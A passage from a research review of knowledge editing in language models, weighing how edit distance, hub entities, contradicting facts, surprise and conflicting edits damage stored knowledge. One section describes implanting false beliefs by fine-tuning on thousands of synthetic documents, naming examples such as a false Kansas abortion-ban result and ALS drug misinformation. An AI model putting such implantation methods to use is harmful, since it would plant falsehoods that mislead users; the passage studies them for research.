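where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, take three entities on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2. The distances between pairs are 1, 1 and 2. If an edit moves the last entity to position 3, they become 1, 2 and 3. Each distance appears twice in the matrix, so the norm of the change is √(2 × (0 + 1 + 1)) = 2 and the norm of the original is √(2 × (1 + 1 + 4)) ≈ 3.46, which gives R ≈ 0.58. The measure is zero if every distance stays the same. If two entities swap places, it is generally above zero even though the overall shape looks the same, which makes sense because the model would now confuse the two.

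For ROME's counterfactual edits, average distortion in the edited plan was 1.80 at distance one, 21.93 at distance two, 26.22 at distance three and 27.90 at distance four. (The paper doesn't say whether these are ratios or percentages, but the comparison holds either way.) Both distortion and damage jumped between distances one and two. Distortion also predicted which corrective edits would do harm. Some corrections left the rings intact and reduced accuracy only slightly, while others destroyed both the rings and the accuracy. A linear fit between distortion and lost accuracy explained about 90% of the variation (r² = 0.905).

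Nishi and colleagues argue that choosing the edit distance comes close to intervening on the geometry itself. They regard the results as compelling evidence that the distortion causes the errors, though they "do not claim formal proof". Their caution is warranted because choosing a distance changes the whole edit, including the size of the weight change. A large weight change would be expected to both move the internal vectors and spoil the answers, so distortion and errors would be correlated even if the shape of the rings had no special importance. The vectors also sit between the edited layer and the output, so the distortion measure may largely reflect the same failure one step earlier.

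The other methods fit the account less well. At distance two, MEMIT distorted the edited plan much less than ROME did (8.58 against 21.93) but reduced recall nearly as much (57.98 points against 67.01). Nishi and colleagues say the link between distance and distortion holds robustly for all four methods, but beyond distance two it is weak for the three newer ones. In the edited plan, distortion under MEMIT and AlphaEdit rose slightly from distance two to distance three, then fell at distance four, while the damage under MEMIT kept rising. Under PMET, distortion barely changed after distance two.

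The edits may also have differed in how long they trained. ROME's search for the new value could take 5 to 500 steps, stopping when the model gave the required answer, and a distant answer probably took more steps. So the experiment held the number of edits and the method constant, but not the length of the search or the size of the change. A useful control would add random weight changes of the same size as the real ones. If random changes did as much harm, the content of the edit would matter only because it determines how large the change has to be.

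### Months and cities in pretrained models

To test whether the effect of distance exists outside their artificial world, Nishi and colleagues used the months of the year, which form a ring in the internal vectors of some language models. They edited Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". They changed the correct answer, September, to August (distance one), July (distance two) or June (distance three). Using 12 starting months and gaps of eight, nine or ten months, they made 36 edits at each distance. They made these with MEMIT in batches of four, in the same order each time.

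They then tested the model on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. As the edit distance grew, accuracy gradually declined and the ring of months became more distorted. The number of edits, their order and the method were the same at every distance, so they can't explain the decline. The exam questions have little to do with the calendar, so the harm spread well beyond the edited topic.

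The test is still narrow, since it covers one model and one kind of fact and has no corrective edits for comparison. It also uses 36 edits, far more than the single edits in the artificial world, and again does not match the size of the weight changes. Nishi and colleagues found the same pattern of distortion in Mamba 2.8B, which is not a Transformer, but they couldn't run the exam questions on it because it had no training in following instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the model also lost ability.

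Most facts aren't arranged in a ring, so the researchers also tested edits to facts about cities. They took the five largest cities in each of five European countries and used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, moving each city to a different country. They measured edit distance as the distance between the countries' vectors inside the model. By that measure, France was closer to Spain than to the United Kingdom, and moving Paris to the United Kingdom caused more distortion than moving it to Spain.

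Across all 25 cities, moving a city to the farthest country caused about 15% more distortion on average than moving it to the closest one. This difference is small compared with the twelvefold increase from distance one to distance two in the artificial world. The test is also somewhat circular, because the researchers used the model's internal vectors both to define distance and to measure distortion. The experiment is a reasonable first attempt at measuring distance where there is no ring, but it provides almost no evidence about damage, because the researchers didn't report whether the model lost more facts after the farther moves.

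### Subjects with many facts

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, asked whether deleting a fact does more harm when the fact is about a well-connected entity. They created two artificial worlds, each with 200 entities and up to 50 relations. In one, any two entities are equally likely to be linked, so most entities have a similar number of facts. In the other, a few hubs have many facts and most entities have few, which is closer to how real-world knowledge is distributed.

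The models used the GPT-2 architecture with 6, 12 or 24 layers and were trained on three-word sentences, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Every entity and relation had five interchangeable names. The models saw only 20% of the possible sentences in training but got about 99% of all of them right, so they had learned which names meant the same thing.

To delete a fact, the researchers used ROME to change its object to a special entity that stands for "deleted". This controls well for content because the new object is always the same. No edit is truer than another, and the edits differ only in their subject and the fact it loses. The researchers measured the drop in accuracy over all the facts in the artificial world and compared it with the subject's degree.

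| World | Layers | Correlation between degree and damage | Largest loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Even | 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Even | 24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Hubs | 6 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Hubs | 12 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Hubs | 24 | 0.75 | 1.13 |

In the world with hubs, the correlation is very strong. It is weak in the even world, but degree may still have an effect there, because the entities differ too little in degree for an effect to be visible. Even in the world with hubs, the most harmful deletion lowered accuracy by only 1.13 percentage points. Takahashi and colleagues call such side effects catastrophic because a small share of a real model's knowledge would be a large number of facts. That may be true, but only if the share stays the same in a model that stores far more facts.

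### Does the damage leave the hub?

A simpler explanation for the correlation is that a hub has more facts of its own to lose. If an edit always destroyed half of its subject's facts and nothing else, then in a world of 1,000 facts, editing a hub with 20 facts would destroy 10 (1% of the total), and editing an ordinary entity with 4 would destroy 2 (0.2%). Damage would then be perfectly correlated with degree, even though no edit damaged facts about other subjects and each entity lost the same share of its facts.

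To tell the two explanations apart, one would measure the share of the subject's own facts that the model lost after each edit and the share of facts about other subjects that it lost, then compare both with the subject's degree. The loss among other subjects should rise with degree if editing hubs does more damage to the rest of the model, and stay near zero if the correlation is only a result of counting.

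The same group published part of this measurement a year later in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025), using the same two kinds of world and models with identical accuracy scores. After an edit, the models kept only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject, but 99.05% to 99.96% of the facts about other subjects that shared the edited relation. The models got between 99.05% and 99.89% of all facts right before any edit, so there may have been no loss in this second group.

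A rough calculation supports the counting explanation. The 200 entities have five names each, or 1,000 names in total, so an average name is the subject of about 0.1% of the test sentences. If an edit damages only sentences that begin with the edited name, the overall loss should be about 0.1% multiplied by the share of the subject's facts that the model lost. The table compares this prediction with the average loss from the 2024 experiment.

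| World | Layers | Share of subject's other facts lost | Predicted overall loss (points) | Measured overall loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 43% | 0.043 | 0.05 |
| Even | 12 | 60% | 0.060 | 0.07 |
| Even | 24 | 64% | 0.064 | 0.07 |
| Hubs | 6 | 52% | 0.052 | 0.05 |
| Hubs | 12 | 75% | 0.075 | 0.09 |
| Hubs | 24 | 83% | 0.083 | 0.09 |

The match is close, given that the measured losses are reported to only two decimal places and include the edited fact itself. It depends on the assumption that an edit to one of an entity's names does not affect the other four, which neither paper tests. But the match implies that little of the measured loss comes from damage to other subjects, so most of the correlation between degree and damage probably arises because hubs have more facts to lose.

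Hubs might still be more fragile as well as larger, because at every depth, subjects in the world with hubs lost a larger share of their facts than subjects in the even world did. Takahashi and colleagues don't break the share down by degree, so we can't tell from their figures whether the hubs are responsible. They also don't report separately on facts that have the edited subject as their object, where one might expect damage to spread from one subject to another. The flip rates that Zhang and colleagues compute for pretrained models avoid some of these problems because they are shares rather than counts.

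The 2025 experiment also measured the size of each edit as the distance the subject's internal vector moved. In the 6- and 12-layer models with hubs, larger edits were correlated with more damage (rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.71), so the effects of degree and edit size are hard to separate. In the 24-layer model, edit size had no detectable relationship with damage (−0.05), while degree had a very strong one (0.94). At least in that model, edit size doesn't explain why editing hubs did more damage.

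Degree is also tied to frequency in these worlds, because entities with more facts are named in more training sentences. Iofinova and Alistarh cite a 2025 experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, also on artificial data, which found that facts repeated more often in training are harder to remove and that removing them damages the model. To separate degree from frequency, a researcher could repeat the few facts about some poorly connected entities until those entities appear in as many training sentences as the hubs.

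### Why one edit can cost 78 points or almost nothing

Both groups used ROME to change one fact in models trained on a small artificial world. The damage reached every ring in Nishi and colleagues' model, but in Takahashi and colleagues' models it rarely seems to have spread beyond the edited subject.

The edits in the second case also shifted the edited layer's output for other subjects. Takahashi and colleagues measured the size of this shift for each edit. In the 24-layer model with hubs, the average was 5.87 for facts about the edited subject and 4.70 for facts about other subjects that shared its relation. Although these shifts were similar in size, the model lost 83% of the facts about the edited subject and almost none of the others, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to whether the model will retain a fact.

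Crowding could explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Nishi and colleagues' model had to fit 2,048 possible answers into vectors of 24 numbers, so many answers must lie close together and a modest shift can turn one into another. Takahashi and colleagues' models had only 200 entities, and GPT-2 models normally have vectors of at least 768 numbers, leaving plenty of room between answers. If so, the collapse after a single distant edit is partly due to the small size of the model's vectors. Llama 3's gradual decline, even after 36 edits, is consistent with this explanation.

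Crowding alone doesn't explain why near edits were much safer than distant ones, since both were made in the same cramped model. But it may exaggerate the effect or be necessary for it. Nobody seems to have trained the same rings into models of different widths, which would show whether distance still matters when the answers have more room.

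## Fine-tuning experiments that compare new facts with contradicting ones

Every false edit in Nishi and colleagues' ring world contradicted something the model had learned, so their results can't show whether a fact that contradicts nothing would have been safer. Clemente and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, three models from 2019 to 2021. They conclude that models can safely learn facts that fit with what they have already learned, but that learning contradicting facts destroys unrelated knowledge.

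### Three stages of training

The experiments start with a model trained on 2,000 facts derived from CounterFact. The test of new facts adds a second stage, in which the model learns another 1,000. The test of contradicting facts also adds a third, in which the model learns a different object for the facts from the second stage. For example, the second stage might teach it that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French, and the third that it is English. Both tests measure how many of the first 2,000 facts, which are unrelated to the later ones, the model still recalls.

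The researchers also tried to protect the old facts by letting training change only some of the model's neurons (here, the individual outputs of the attention and feed-forward matrices). They called neurons "stubborn" if the first stage used them heavily and "plastic" if it rarely used them. They also identified the neurons that the new facts would change most. In GPT-2 small, they selected at most 20,000 neurons, roughly a quarter of the total. If new facts do harm by overwriting the neurons that hold old ones, training only the plastic neurons should prevent that harm.

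After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, GPT-2 small still recalled about 93% of the old facts, and over 98% when only rarely used neurons could change. Contradicting facts had a very different effect, as the table shows. The first number in each cell is the percentage of old facts that GPT-2 small still recalled, and the second is the percentage of contradicting facts that it learned.

| Method | 10 contradicting facts | 100 | 1,000 |
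|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
| 8,000 neurons that the facts would change most | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
| 20,000 rarely used neurons | 73.5 / 75.2 | 31.7 / 58.6 | 7.7 / 99.6 |
| 8,000 rarely used neurons | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| ROME | 89.1 / 24.0 | 43.1 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 / 0.0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 19.8 |

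Restricting training to rarely used neurons gave no lasting protection. With 1,000 contradicting facts and 20,000 such neurons, the model kept only 7.7% of its old facts, the worst result in the table. GPT-2 XL also lost much of its old knowledge to contradicting facts, and GPT-J showed the same tendency. The 2,000 tracked facts are a smaller part of the larger models' knowledge, so Clemente and colleagues warn that an update that looks harmless on those facts could still damage other knowledge.

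The last two rows cover only contradicting facts, so they can't show whether ROME or MEMIT would have damaged fewer old facts when adding new ones. Retention also has to be read alongside edit success. MEMIT preserved 96.2% of the old facts in the ten-fact test, but none of its ten edits succeeded. ROME preserved 89.1% but made fewer than a quarter of the requested changes.

### Was contradiction the cause?

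The comparison is biased against the contradicting facts in two ways. They come in a third stage, after the old facts have already been through an extra round of training, and in full fine-tuning the contradicting facts needed twice as many passes as new facts. A rough calculation suggests that these differences can't account for most of the loss. If the contradicting stage counts as two ordinary rounds, the model has been through three rounds since it learned the old facts. If each round preserved 93% of them, the model would keep 0.93³, or about 80%, but it kept 18.2%.

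The calculation is only a guide, because forgetting may not happen at a constant rate. But the LoRA runs with equal settings support the same conclusion, so training length is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The size of the weight change is still uncontrolled. Two runs with the same number of steps can move the weights by very different distances, depending on whether successive steps point in the same direction or partly cancel out. Restricting the number of neurons doesn't control the size either, since each neuron can change by a large or small amount.

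The learning rate, which scales each step, may also have exaggerated the damage. Clemente and colleagues chose it by how well a model learned 10,000 facts, not by how much it retained afterwards. For GPT-2 small they used 5 × 10⁻⁴, at least 50 times the rates they tried for GPT-2 XL. A high rate doesn't explain why new facts did so much less damage in the same model, and the damage also appeared in GPT-2 XL at its lower rate. But the 18.2% figure probably reflects this training setup as much as it reflects contradiction.

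The experiment had no group of updates in which true facts corrected stored falsehoods, so it can't separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of falsehood. For example, it can't show whether replacing Sunak with Starmer as prime minister would be as destructive as replacing him with someone who never held the office. It also didn't control how far the new objects were from the old ones, and that distance made a large difference in the ring world.

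### Why were ten facts as harmful as a thousand?

After full fine-tuning on ten contradicting facts, the model kept only 10.7% of its old facts, less than it kept after a thousand. The standard deviation between runs was 8.2 percentage points, so the difference may be chance. But if each contradiction added its own damage, ten should have done far less than a thousand.

Overfitting could explain this. Ten short sentences can fit into a single batch, so every training step can push the weights in nearly the same direction. A thousand facts push them in many directions, and the updates partly cancel out. Training repeatedly on any ten sentences might therefore damage the model, whether or not they contradict anything. Training on ten new facts would test this, but the experiments with new facts all used 1,000.

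The scores on reworded facts fit this explanation but don't prove it. The model gave the new answer to 57.6% of reworded prompts after training on ten facts, compared with 44.2% after training on a thousand. It may have learned the ten facts better, or it may have started giving those few answers to all sorts of prompts. A list of its wrong answers to the old facts would help show which happened.

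Overfitting explains the restricted updates less convincingly, since damage there did grow with the number of facts. When training changed only the 8,000 most relevant neurons, recall of old facts was 59.6% after ten contradictions and 19.9% after a thousand. The model learned nearly all the contradicting facts in both cases, so the edits' success rate doesn't explain the difference.

In other runs, the model lost old facts even though it barely learned the contradicting ones. With 8,000 rarely used neurons and 100 contradicting facts, it learned 5.9% of them and still lost more than half of its old knowledge. The damage there must come from the attempt to install the contradicting facts rather than from holding two incompatible beliefs, since the model hardly learned the second belief. A fact the model fails to learn may keep producing a large prediction error, so training keeps changing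 the weights. But difficulty alone can't explain the loss, because new facts that contradicted nothing were also hard to write into rarely used neurons, and the old facts survived.

### Detecting a contradiction before training

If contradicting facts are dangerous, it would help to identify them in advance. Clemente and colleagues built a classifier that labels a statement as familiar, novel or contradicting. Its inputs were the model's activations (the values its neurons produce while it processes the statement) and its gradients (how training on the statement would change it). The best version was right 94.7% of the time on a pretrained model and 99.5% on one they had fine-tuned on the familiar facts.

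Internal signals were unnecessary, since a classifier that used only the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words reached 98.3% on the pretrained model. A classifier that used only four probabilities for the statement's own words reached 85.2%. This makes sense because a familiar object should be probable, a contradicting object should be improbable and have a strong rival, and for a novel fact the model may assign similar probabilities to many objects.

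The novel facts may have made the classifier's task too easy. Clemente and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent them, asking it to move as far as possible from the original facts while keeping some logic. One sentence about reaching a university in Madrid became one about a floating academy among the clouds. A classifier could recognise many such statements by their fantastical names. Most novel facts that a developer wants to add, such as the appointment of a little-known official, look much more ordinary, and it is unclear how accurate the classifier would be on those.

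Even a perfect classifier that warned developers before an update would flag both Starmer's appointment and a malicious falsehood. A developer who refused every flagged fact could never correct the model's errors. The three categories also don't measure how much damage an edit does, so two contradictions with very different consequences would get the same label.

Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping the old fact and adding context to the new one, as people do when they distinguish "before" from "after". For example, a model could learn that Sunak was prime minister until July 2024 and that Starmer succeeded him. This would make a contradicting update more like a novel one, but they leave the idea to future work.

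### Surprise as a graded predictor

Contradiction is a yes-or-no category in these experiments, but a model's confidence varies from one answer to another. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) instead tested a graded property, namely how improbable a key word is in its context before the model trains on the text.

The experiments used 1,320 short texts, most of them generated by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ranged from true statements through strange stories and outright falsehoods to scrambled words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician", with 110 texts per keyword. After learning from one text that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

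Sun and colleagues call this spillover priming. They measure it with test prompts on the same theme as the keyword, such as "The color of sand typically is", and compute

S = average over the prompts T of P_after(keyword | T) / P_before(keyword | T)

If the probability of "vermilion" after a prompt rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes a ratio of 100. The word is still unlikely, so a large ratio doesn't always change the model's answer. All 110 texts with the same keyword share the same test prompts and starting probabilities, so differences between their ratios must come from what the model learned.

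Each text filled one of the eight places in a training batch for 20 or 40 consecutive steps, depending on the task, and ordinary training data filled the other seven. The researchers restarted the process for every text so that earlier texts could not interfere with later ones. They tested versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama.

Of the eight properties measured before training, the keyword's probability correlated most reliably with later priming. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and caused very little when it was higher. The relationship held across all three model families. It appeared after only three exposures to a text, even when the exposures were spaced 20 steps apart.

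This is better evidence for an effect of content than a comparison between two groups of facts, because the effect is graded and training length can't explain it. But the score measures a different kind of damage. It records how much a new word turns up where it doesn't belong, not how many correct answers are lost, although both can happen at once, as when "vermilion" displaces a confident "gray". Priming was also much weaker on other themes, so learning a strange fact about a colour did little to answers about countries or jobs, whereas Clemente and colleagues found losses throughout a set of unrelated facts. Sun and colleagues included ordinary examples in each batch, which may have helped to limit changes to the rest of the model.

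### Changing the surprise without changing the claim

A correlation could arise because improbable texts differ from probable ones in other ways. To test this, Sun and colleagues rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, to make the keyword less surprising. One original text described a ripe banana as vermilion. The rewritten version described the banana as a bright red-orange before using the word "vermilion".

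The claim was still false and still contradicted what any model has learned about bananas. Yet median priming fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Some of the drop could be due to chance, because the 48 texts were picked for having the worst scores, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But that would apply equally to other ways of rewriting the same texts, and neither rearranging their sentences nor spelling out their consequences reduced priming as much.

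This result suggests that falsehood and contradiction do not determine spillover by themselves, but it doesn't show that total spillover fell. In the new version, the model has to predict "red-orange", which is also a surprising colour for a banana, before it reaches "vermilion". The score counts only the keyword, so some of the spillover may have moved to other words. Sun and colleagues describe the method as sharing the surprise among several words, and they suggest that future measurements include synonyms and related terms.

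A second intervention changed the weight update instead of the text. After training PaLM 2, the researchers undid the largest 8% of its parameter changes. This reduced median priming by 96%, while the model largely retained the learned text and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results were similar for Gemma and Llama. The same fact can therefore cause a lot of spillover or very little, depending on which weight changes are kept.

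Sun and colleagues say they do not yet know why surprising texts do more harm. One possible explanation is that these texts require larger changes, since a word's probability has to rise much further from 0.00001 than from 0.1 to make the word a confident prediction. In PaLM 2, priming did rise together with memorisation over the first five training steps. In Llama and Gemma it did not, even though surprise predicted priming in those models as well.

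### Contradiction is more than improbability

A fact that contradicts a model's confident prediction always has a low probability under that model. If the model gives "French" a probability of 0.9 as someone's mother tongue, no other language can have more than 0.1. But a new fact can also be improbable without contradicting anything. It is therefore possible that contradicting facts do more harm only because they are less probable.

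The mathematics of fine-tuning shows what contradiction could add. A model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For the standard training error, the derivative with respect to the score of word *a* is

p(a) − y(a)

where p(a) is the word's current probability and y(a) is 1 for the word that training demands and 0 for all others. Training moves each score in the opposite direction. It raises the new answer by an amount that depends on how improbable it is, and lowers every other answer in proportion to its probability.

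Two facts can have new answers with the same probability, 0.001. One contradicts a stored answer that has a probability of 0.9. The other is novel, and about 20 other answers share the remaining probability, with 0.05 each.

| | Contradicting fact | Novel fact |
|---|---|---|
| Initial push on the new answer | +0.999 | +0.999 |
| Initial push on the strongest rival | −0.9 | −0.05 |
| Size of the whole initial push | 1.34 | 1.02 |
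| How many times likelier the strongest rival is | 900 | 50 |

(The third row is the square root of the sum of the squared pushes.) The initial push for the contradicting fact is about 30% larger and is concentrated on two answers. The new answer also starts further from being the most probable one, which fits the extra passes that Clemente and colleagues needed. These numbers describe only the output, and how the push spreads through the weights depends on the rest of the network.

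Suppressing the old answer could also harm other facts. If training lowers the probability of "French" for Danielle Darrieux, it may also lower it for other French speakers, just as learning "vermilion" for joy raised that word's probability for sand. A novel fact has no single strong answer to suppress. However, suppression can't fully explain the collapse of GPT-2 small, because ten contradictions suppress at most ten answers and the model lost nearly 90% of its old facts.

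An experiment could separate the two properties by matching facts on the probability of the new answer and varying the model's confidence in the old one. Neither Clemente and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues did this. Sun and colleagues' texts could serve as a starting point, since the claim about bananas contradicts something the model has firmly stored, while the claim about joy has no obvious existing answer to replace.

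### New facts can do harm too

Earlier evidence counts against one part of Clemente and colleagues' conclusion, that models learn new facts safely. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on questions and answers and varied the proportion that contained facts the models didn't know. The models learned these examples much more slowly than examples that agreed with what they knew. As they eventually learned them, their tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) rose linearly.

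The two results are less contradictory than they seem. GPT-2 small lost about 7% of its old facts after ordinary fine-tuning on new ones, so new facts did some harm there too. Gekhman and colleagues also use "new" more broadly, for any fact the model can't recall correctly. The model may have no answer, or it may hold a wrong one that the training example contradicts, so some of the harm attributed to new knowledge could come from contradictions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) raises a related problem, that earlier experiments mostly mixed several types of knowledge in the same training run, and uses a setup that separates them.

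Fine-tuning may also lead a model to produce more falsehoods without making it forget anything. According to the same paper, a 2024 analysis found that when fine-tuned models meet a question they can't answer, their responses imitate the responses given for unfamiliar examples in training. If those examples all had confident answers, the model may learn to answer confidently whether or not it knows. A general hallucination score would include these errors, but a flip rate would largely exclude them.

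### Documents written as if a false fact were true

Recent work often implants false facts with a different kind of fine-tuning. Researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, then train the target model on them as though they were ordinary pretraining text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, roughly 20 million tokens in total. Its false facts include bad advice about baking cakes, misinformation about the US approval of Relyvrio as a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, and the claim that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban they in fact rejected.

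These studies mainly measure how firmly the model comes to believe the fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) finds that belief depends most on whether the training documents agree with one another and state the claim directly. How realistic the documents look matters much less, and models do not respond strongly to the standing of the people and institutions making the claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Under pressure in conversation, these models held on to their fact better than models that had learned to take facts from their prompts.

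A model that can defend a false belief over several turns has kept much of its ability, even though it was trained on far more text than the ten short statements Clemente and colleagues used. This is evidence against the idea that any contradiction ruins a model. But conversation is a weak test of factual recall, so the model could still have lost many specific facts.

The documents may also reduce spillover in the same way as the rewritten banana text. An article that explains the supposed Kansas result before stating it makes the statement less surprising and spreads the new information over many words. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by training copies of one model on equally long sets of documents about a plausible falsehood, an implausible one and a true update, then comparing the flip rates on the same unrelated facts. Training more copies on bare statements of each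 fact would show whether spillover depends on the explanation around a claim or on the claim itself.

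## Experiments in which a second edit contradicts the first

Clemente and colleagues tested facts that contradicted what a model had learned in an earlier stage of training, but an edit can also contradict another edit. Anyone who keeps a model up to date will create such conflicts, because offices and records change holders more than once. Li and colleagues appear to have run the first systematic tests of these conflicts, on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Later work has repeated parts of these tests on newer models and added a comparison with edits that share a subject but do not contradict each other.

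### Three kinds of conflict

Li and colleagues built the ConflictEdit dataset from Wikidata, with up to 2,500 pairs of edits for each of two kinds of conflict, reverse and composite. They used a simpler kind, coverage, as a reference.

- A coverage edit changes the same triple twice. For example, the capital of France changes from Paris to Lyon, then from Lyon to Marseille.
- A reverse edit approaches the same relationship from the other end, as when Marie's husband becomes Jacques and Jacques's wife then becomes Maurice.
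- A composite edit creates a conflict through a third fact. The language of *Hamlet* changes from English to French, then the language Shakespeare wrote in changes from French to German. These clash only because Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. This is the tied fact, which neither edit is meant to change.

The Conflict Score is the share of edit pairs after which the newer fact is more probable than the older one. For the reverse pair, the explicit version measures the probability of Maurice after the newer edit's own prompt, "Jacques's wife is". The implicit version tests a fact that should follow from that edit, measuring the probability of Jacques after "Maurice's husband is". Both versions compare this probability with that of the older fact, Jacques after "Marie's husband is".

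Conflict Magnitude measures how far the older fact has faded:

CM = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

where p₁ is the older fact's probability after the first edit and p₂ its probability after both. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the magnitude is 75%. Tied Fact Damage applies the same formula to the tied fact. A high Conflict Magnitude is therefore a success, while high Tied Fact Damage is a loss.

The table gives the results for GPT-J in percent. MEND is a method that trains a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into edits.

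| Measure | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: Conflict Score | 100.00 | 95.88 | 99.80 | 99.64 |
| Reverse: explicit score | 99.60 | 88.92 | 56.84 | 55.16 |
| Reverse: implicit score | 4.16 | 6.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reverse: Conflict Magnitude | 97.20 | 60.72 | 0.06 | −1.18 |
| Composite: implicit score | 88.92 | 73.52 | 29.24 | 49.28 |
| Composite: Conflict Magnitude | 88.98 | 63.99 | 39.27 | 28.78 |
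| Composite: Tied Fact Damage | 89.97 | 42.95 | 81.02 | 64.51 |

### Failing to overwrite is not damage

When the second edit directly contradicted the first, ROME replaced the older fact almost every time, but it never passed the implicit test on reverse edits. Its Conflict Magnitude there was 0.06%, so the second edit left the older fact almost unchanged. This is expected from the algebra, because ROME writes the second edit under the key for Jacques and does not target the value stored under the key for Marie.

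The explicit scores of 57% and 55% are consistent with this. They compare the probabilities of two edits on two different prompts, so we would expect a score near 50% if both edits took hold equally well. After the reverse pair, the model encodes both that Jacques is married to Maurice and that Marie is married to Jacques, and the second edit has not weakened the first. This is a missed ripple effect, and it does not support the idea that a contradiction spreads through a model by itself.

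Fine-tuning, by contrast, cut the older fact's probability by 97%, but the newer fact passed the implicit test only 4% of the time, so the model mostly lost one answer without gaining the other. Li and colleagues say that gradient-based methods are better at detecting the reversed fact. But their fine-tuning was unconstrained, and it may instead have lowered the probability of many related facts at once. The tied fact's probability also fell by 90%, although nothing in the edits required it to change.

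### Why does the tied fact suffer?

Tied Fact Damage is the only number in ConflictEdit that measures harm to a third fact. On GPT-J, the tied fact lost 81% of its probability with ROME, 65% with MEMIT, 43% with MEND and 90% with fine-tuning. The figures for GPT-2 XL were 70%, 25%, 72% and 89%. (MEMIT's low figure there should not earn it much credit, since it also made only 79% of single edits successfully.)

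These losses are large, but the experiment doesn't show that contradiction caused them. Li and colleagues compared the composite pairs with single edits and coverage pairs. They did not test pairs of compatible edits, and they reported Tied Fact Damage only for the composite pairs. The missing control would change the language of *Hamlet* to French, then change a fact about Shakespeare that doesn't conflict with the first edit, such as his birthplace, and check whether the model still names *Hamlet* as his notable work.

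That control matters because the tied fact and the second edit share a subject in both of the paper's worked examples. In one, the tied fact is "The notable work of Shakespeare is Hamlet", and the second edit is about the language Shakespeare wrote in. In the other, the tied fact is that Philip Leakey's mother is Mary Leakey, and the second edit changes his father. ROME uses nearly the same key for two facts about one subject, so the second edit would probably harm the tied fact anyway. In Takahashi and colleagues' artificial worlds, a single ROME edit erased many other facts about its subject, even though there was no earlier edit to contradict.

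Whether the tied fact should survive is also debatable. Someone who accepts that *Hamlet* was written in French and that Shakespeare wrote in German could reasonably conclude that Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*. As Liu and colleagues showed, logic doesn't determine which of several jointly inconsistent facts to give up. The Leakey example also assumes that a child's father is the mother's husband, which is often false, so a model that fails its implicit test may have given a sensible answer. I doubt the models reasoned this way, given how poorly ROME and MEMIT did on the implicit tests, but the measure can't rule it out.

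### A fact edited away and back

A second dataset, RoundEdit, tests whether a model recovers when an editor restores the original fact. Li and colleagues chose questions with several correct answers, such as the awards that the Israeli writer Uri Avnery received. One edit replaces a correct answer (the Sokolov Award) with a false one (Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic), and the next puts the correct answer back. They then checked how the two edits had affected the other correct answers, such as the Right Livelihood Award.

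Distortion measures how much the model's probabilities for the correct answers differ between two points, before the first edit and after the second. It is calculated as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is zero if nothing changed. The Ignore Rate is the share of the other correct answers that became less probable. The table shows both for GPT-J.

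| Method | Distortion, EASY | Distortion, HARD | Ignore Rate, EASY | Ignore Rate, HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.59 | 16.12 | 96.43 | 97.48 |
| MEND | 8.55 | 14.35 | 90.96 | 87.64 |
| ROME | 6.91 | 13.95 | 67.35 | 78.98 |
| MEMIT | 6.44 | 13.50 | 56.91 | 72.03 |
| MEMIT with Multi-Label Editing | 2.11 | 2.72 | 2.48 | 3.84 |

The correct answers to the questions are closely related in meaning in the EASY split but not in the HARD split. The split doesn't depend on how far the false answer is from the true one, although the names suggest a test of edit distance. Distortion is higher in the HARD split, which shows that restoring one answer helps the others less when they have little in common with it.

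No method returned the model to its starting point, even though the two edits cancel out in content. Restoring exactly the old value would undo ROME's weight change, but ROME accepts any value that makes the model answer "Sokolov Award", and nothing in its search keeps the probability of the Right Livelihood Award close to its original level. If that is the reason, first editing in a false answer may be irrelevant, and a single edit reinforcing the Sokolov Award, which the experiment did not test, might cause the same distortion.

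The Ignore Rate counts any drop in the probability of the other answers, however small. If an edit moved those probabilities up or down at random, about half would drop, so MEMIT's 57% in the EASY split is only slightly worse than chance.

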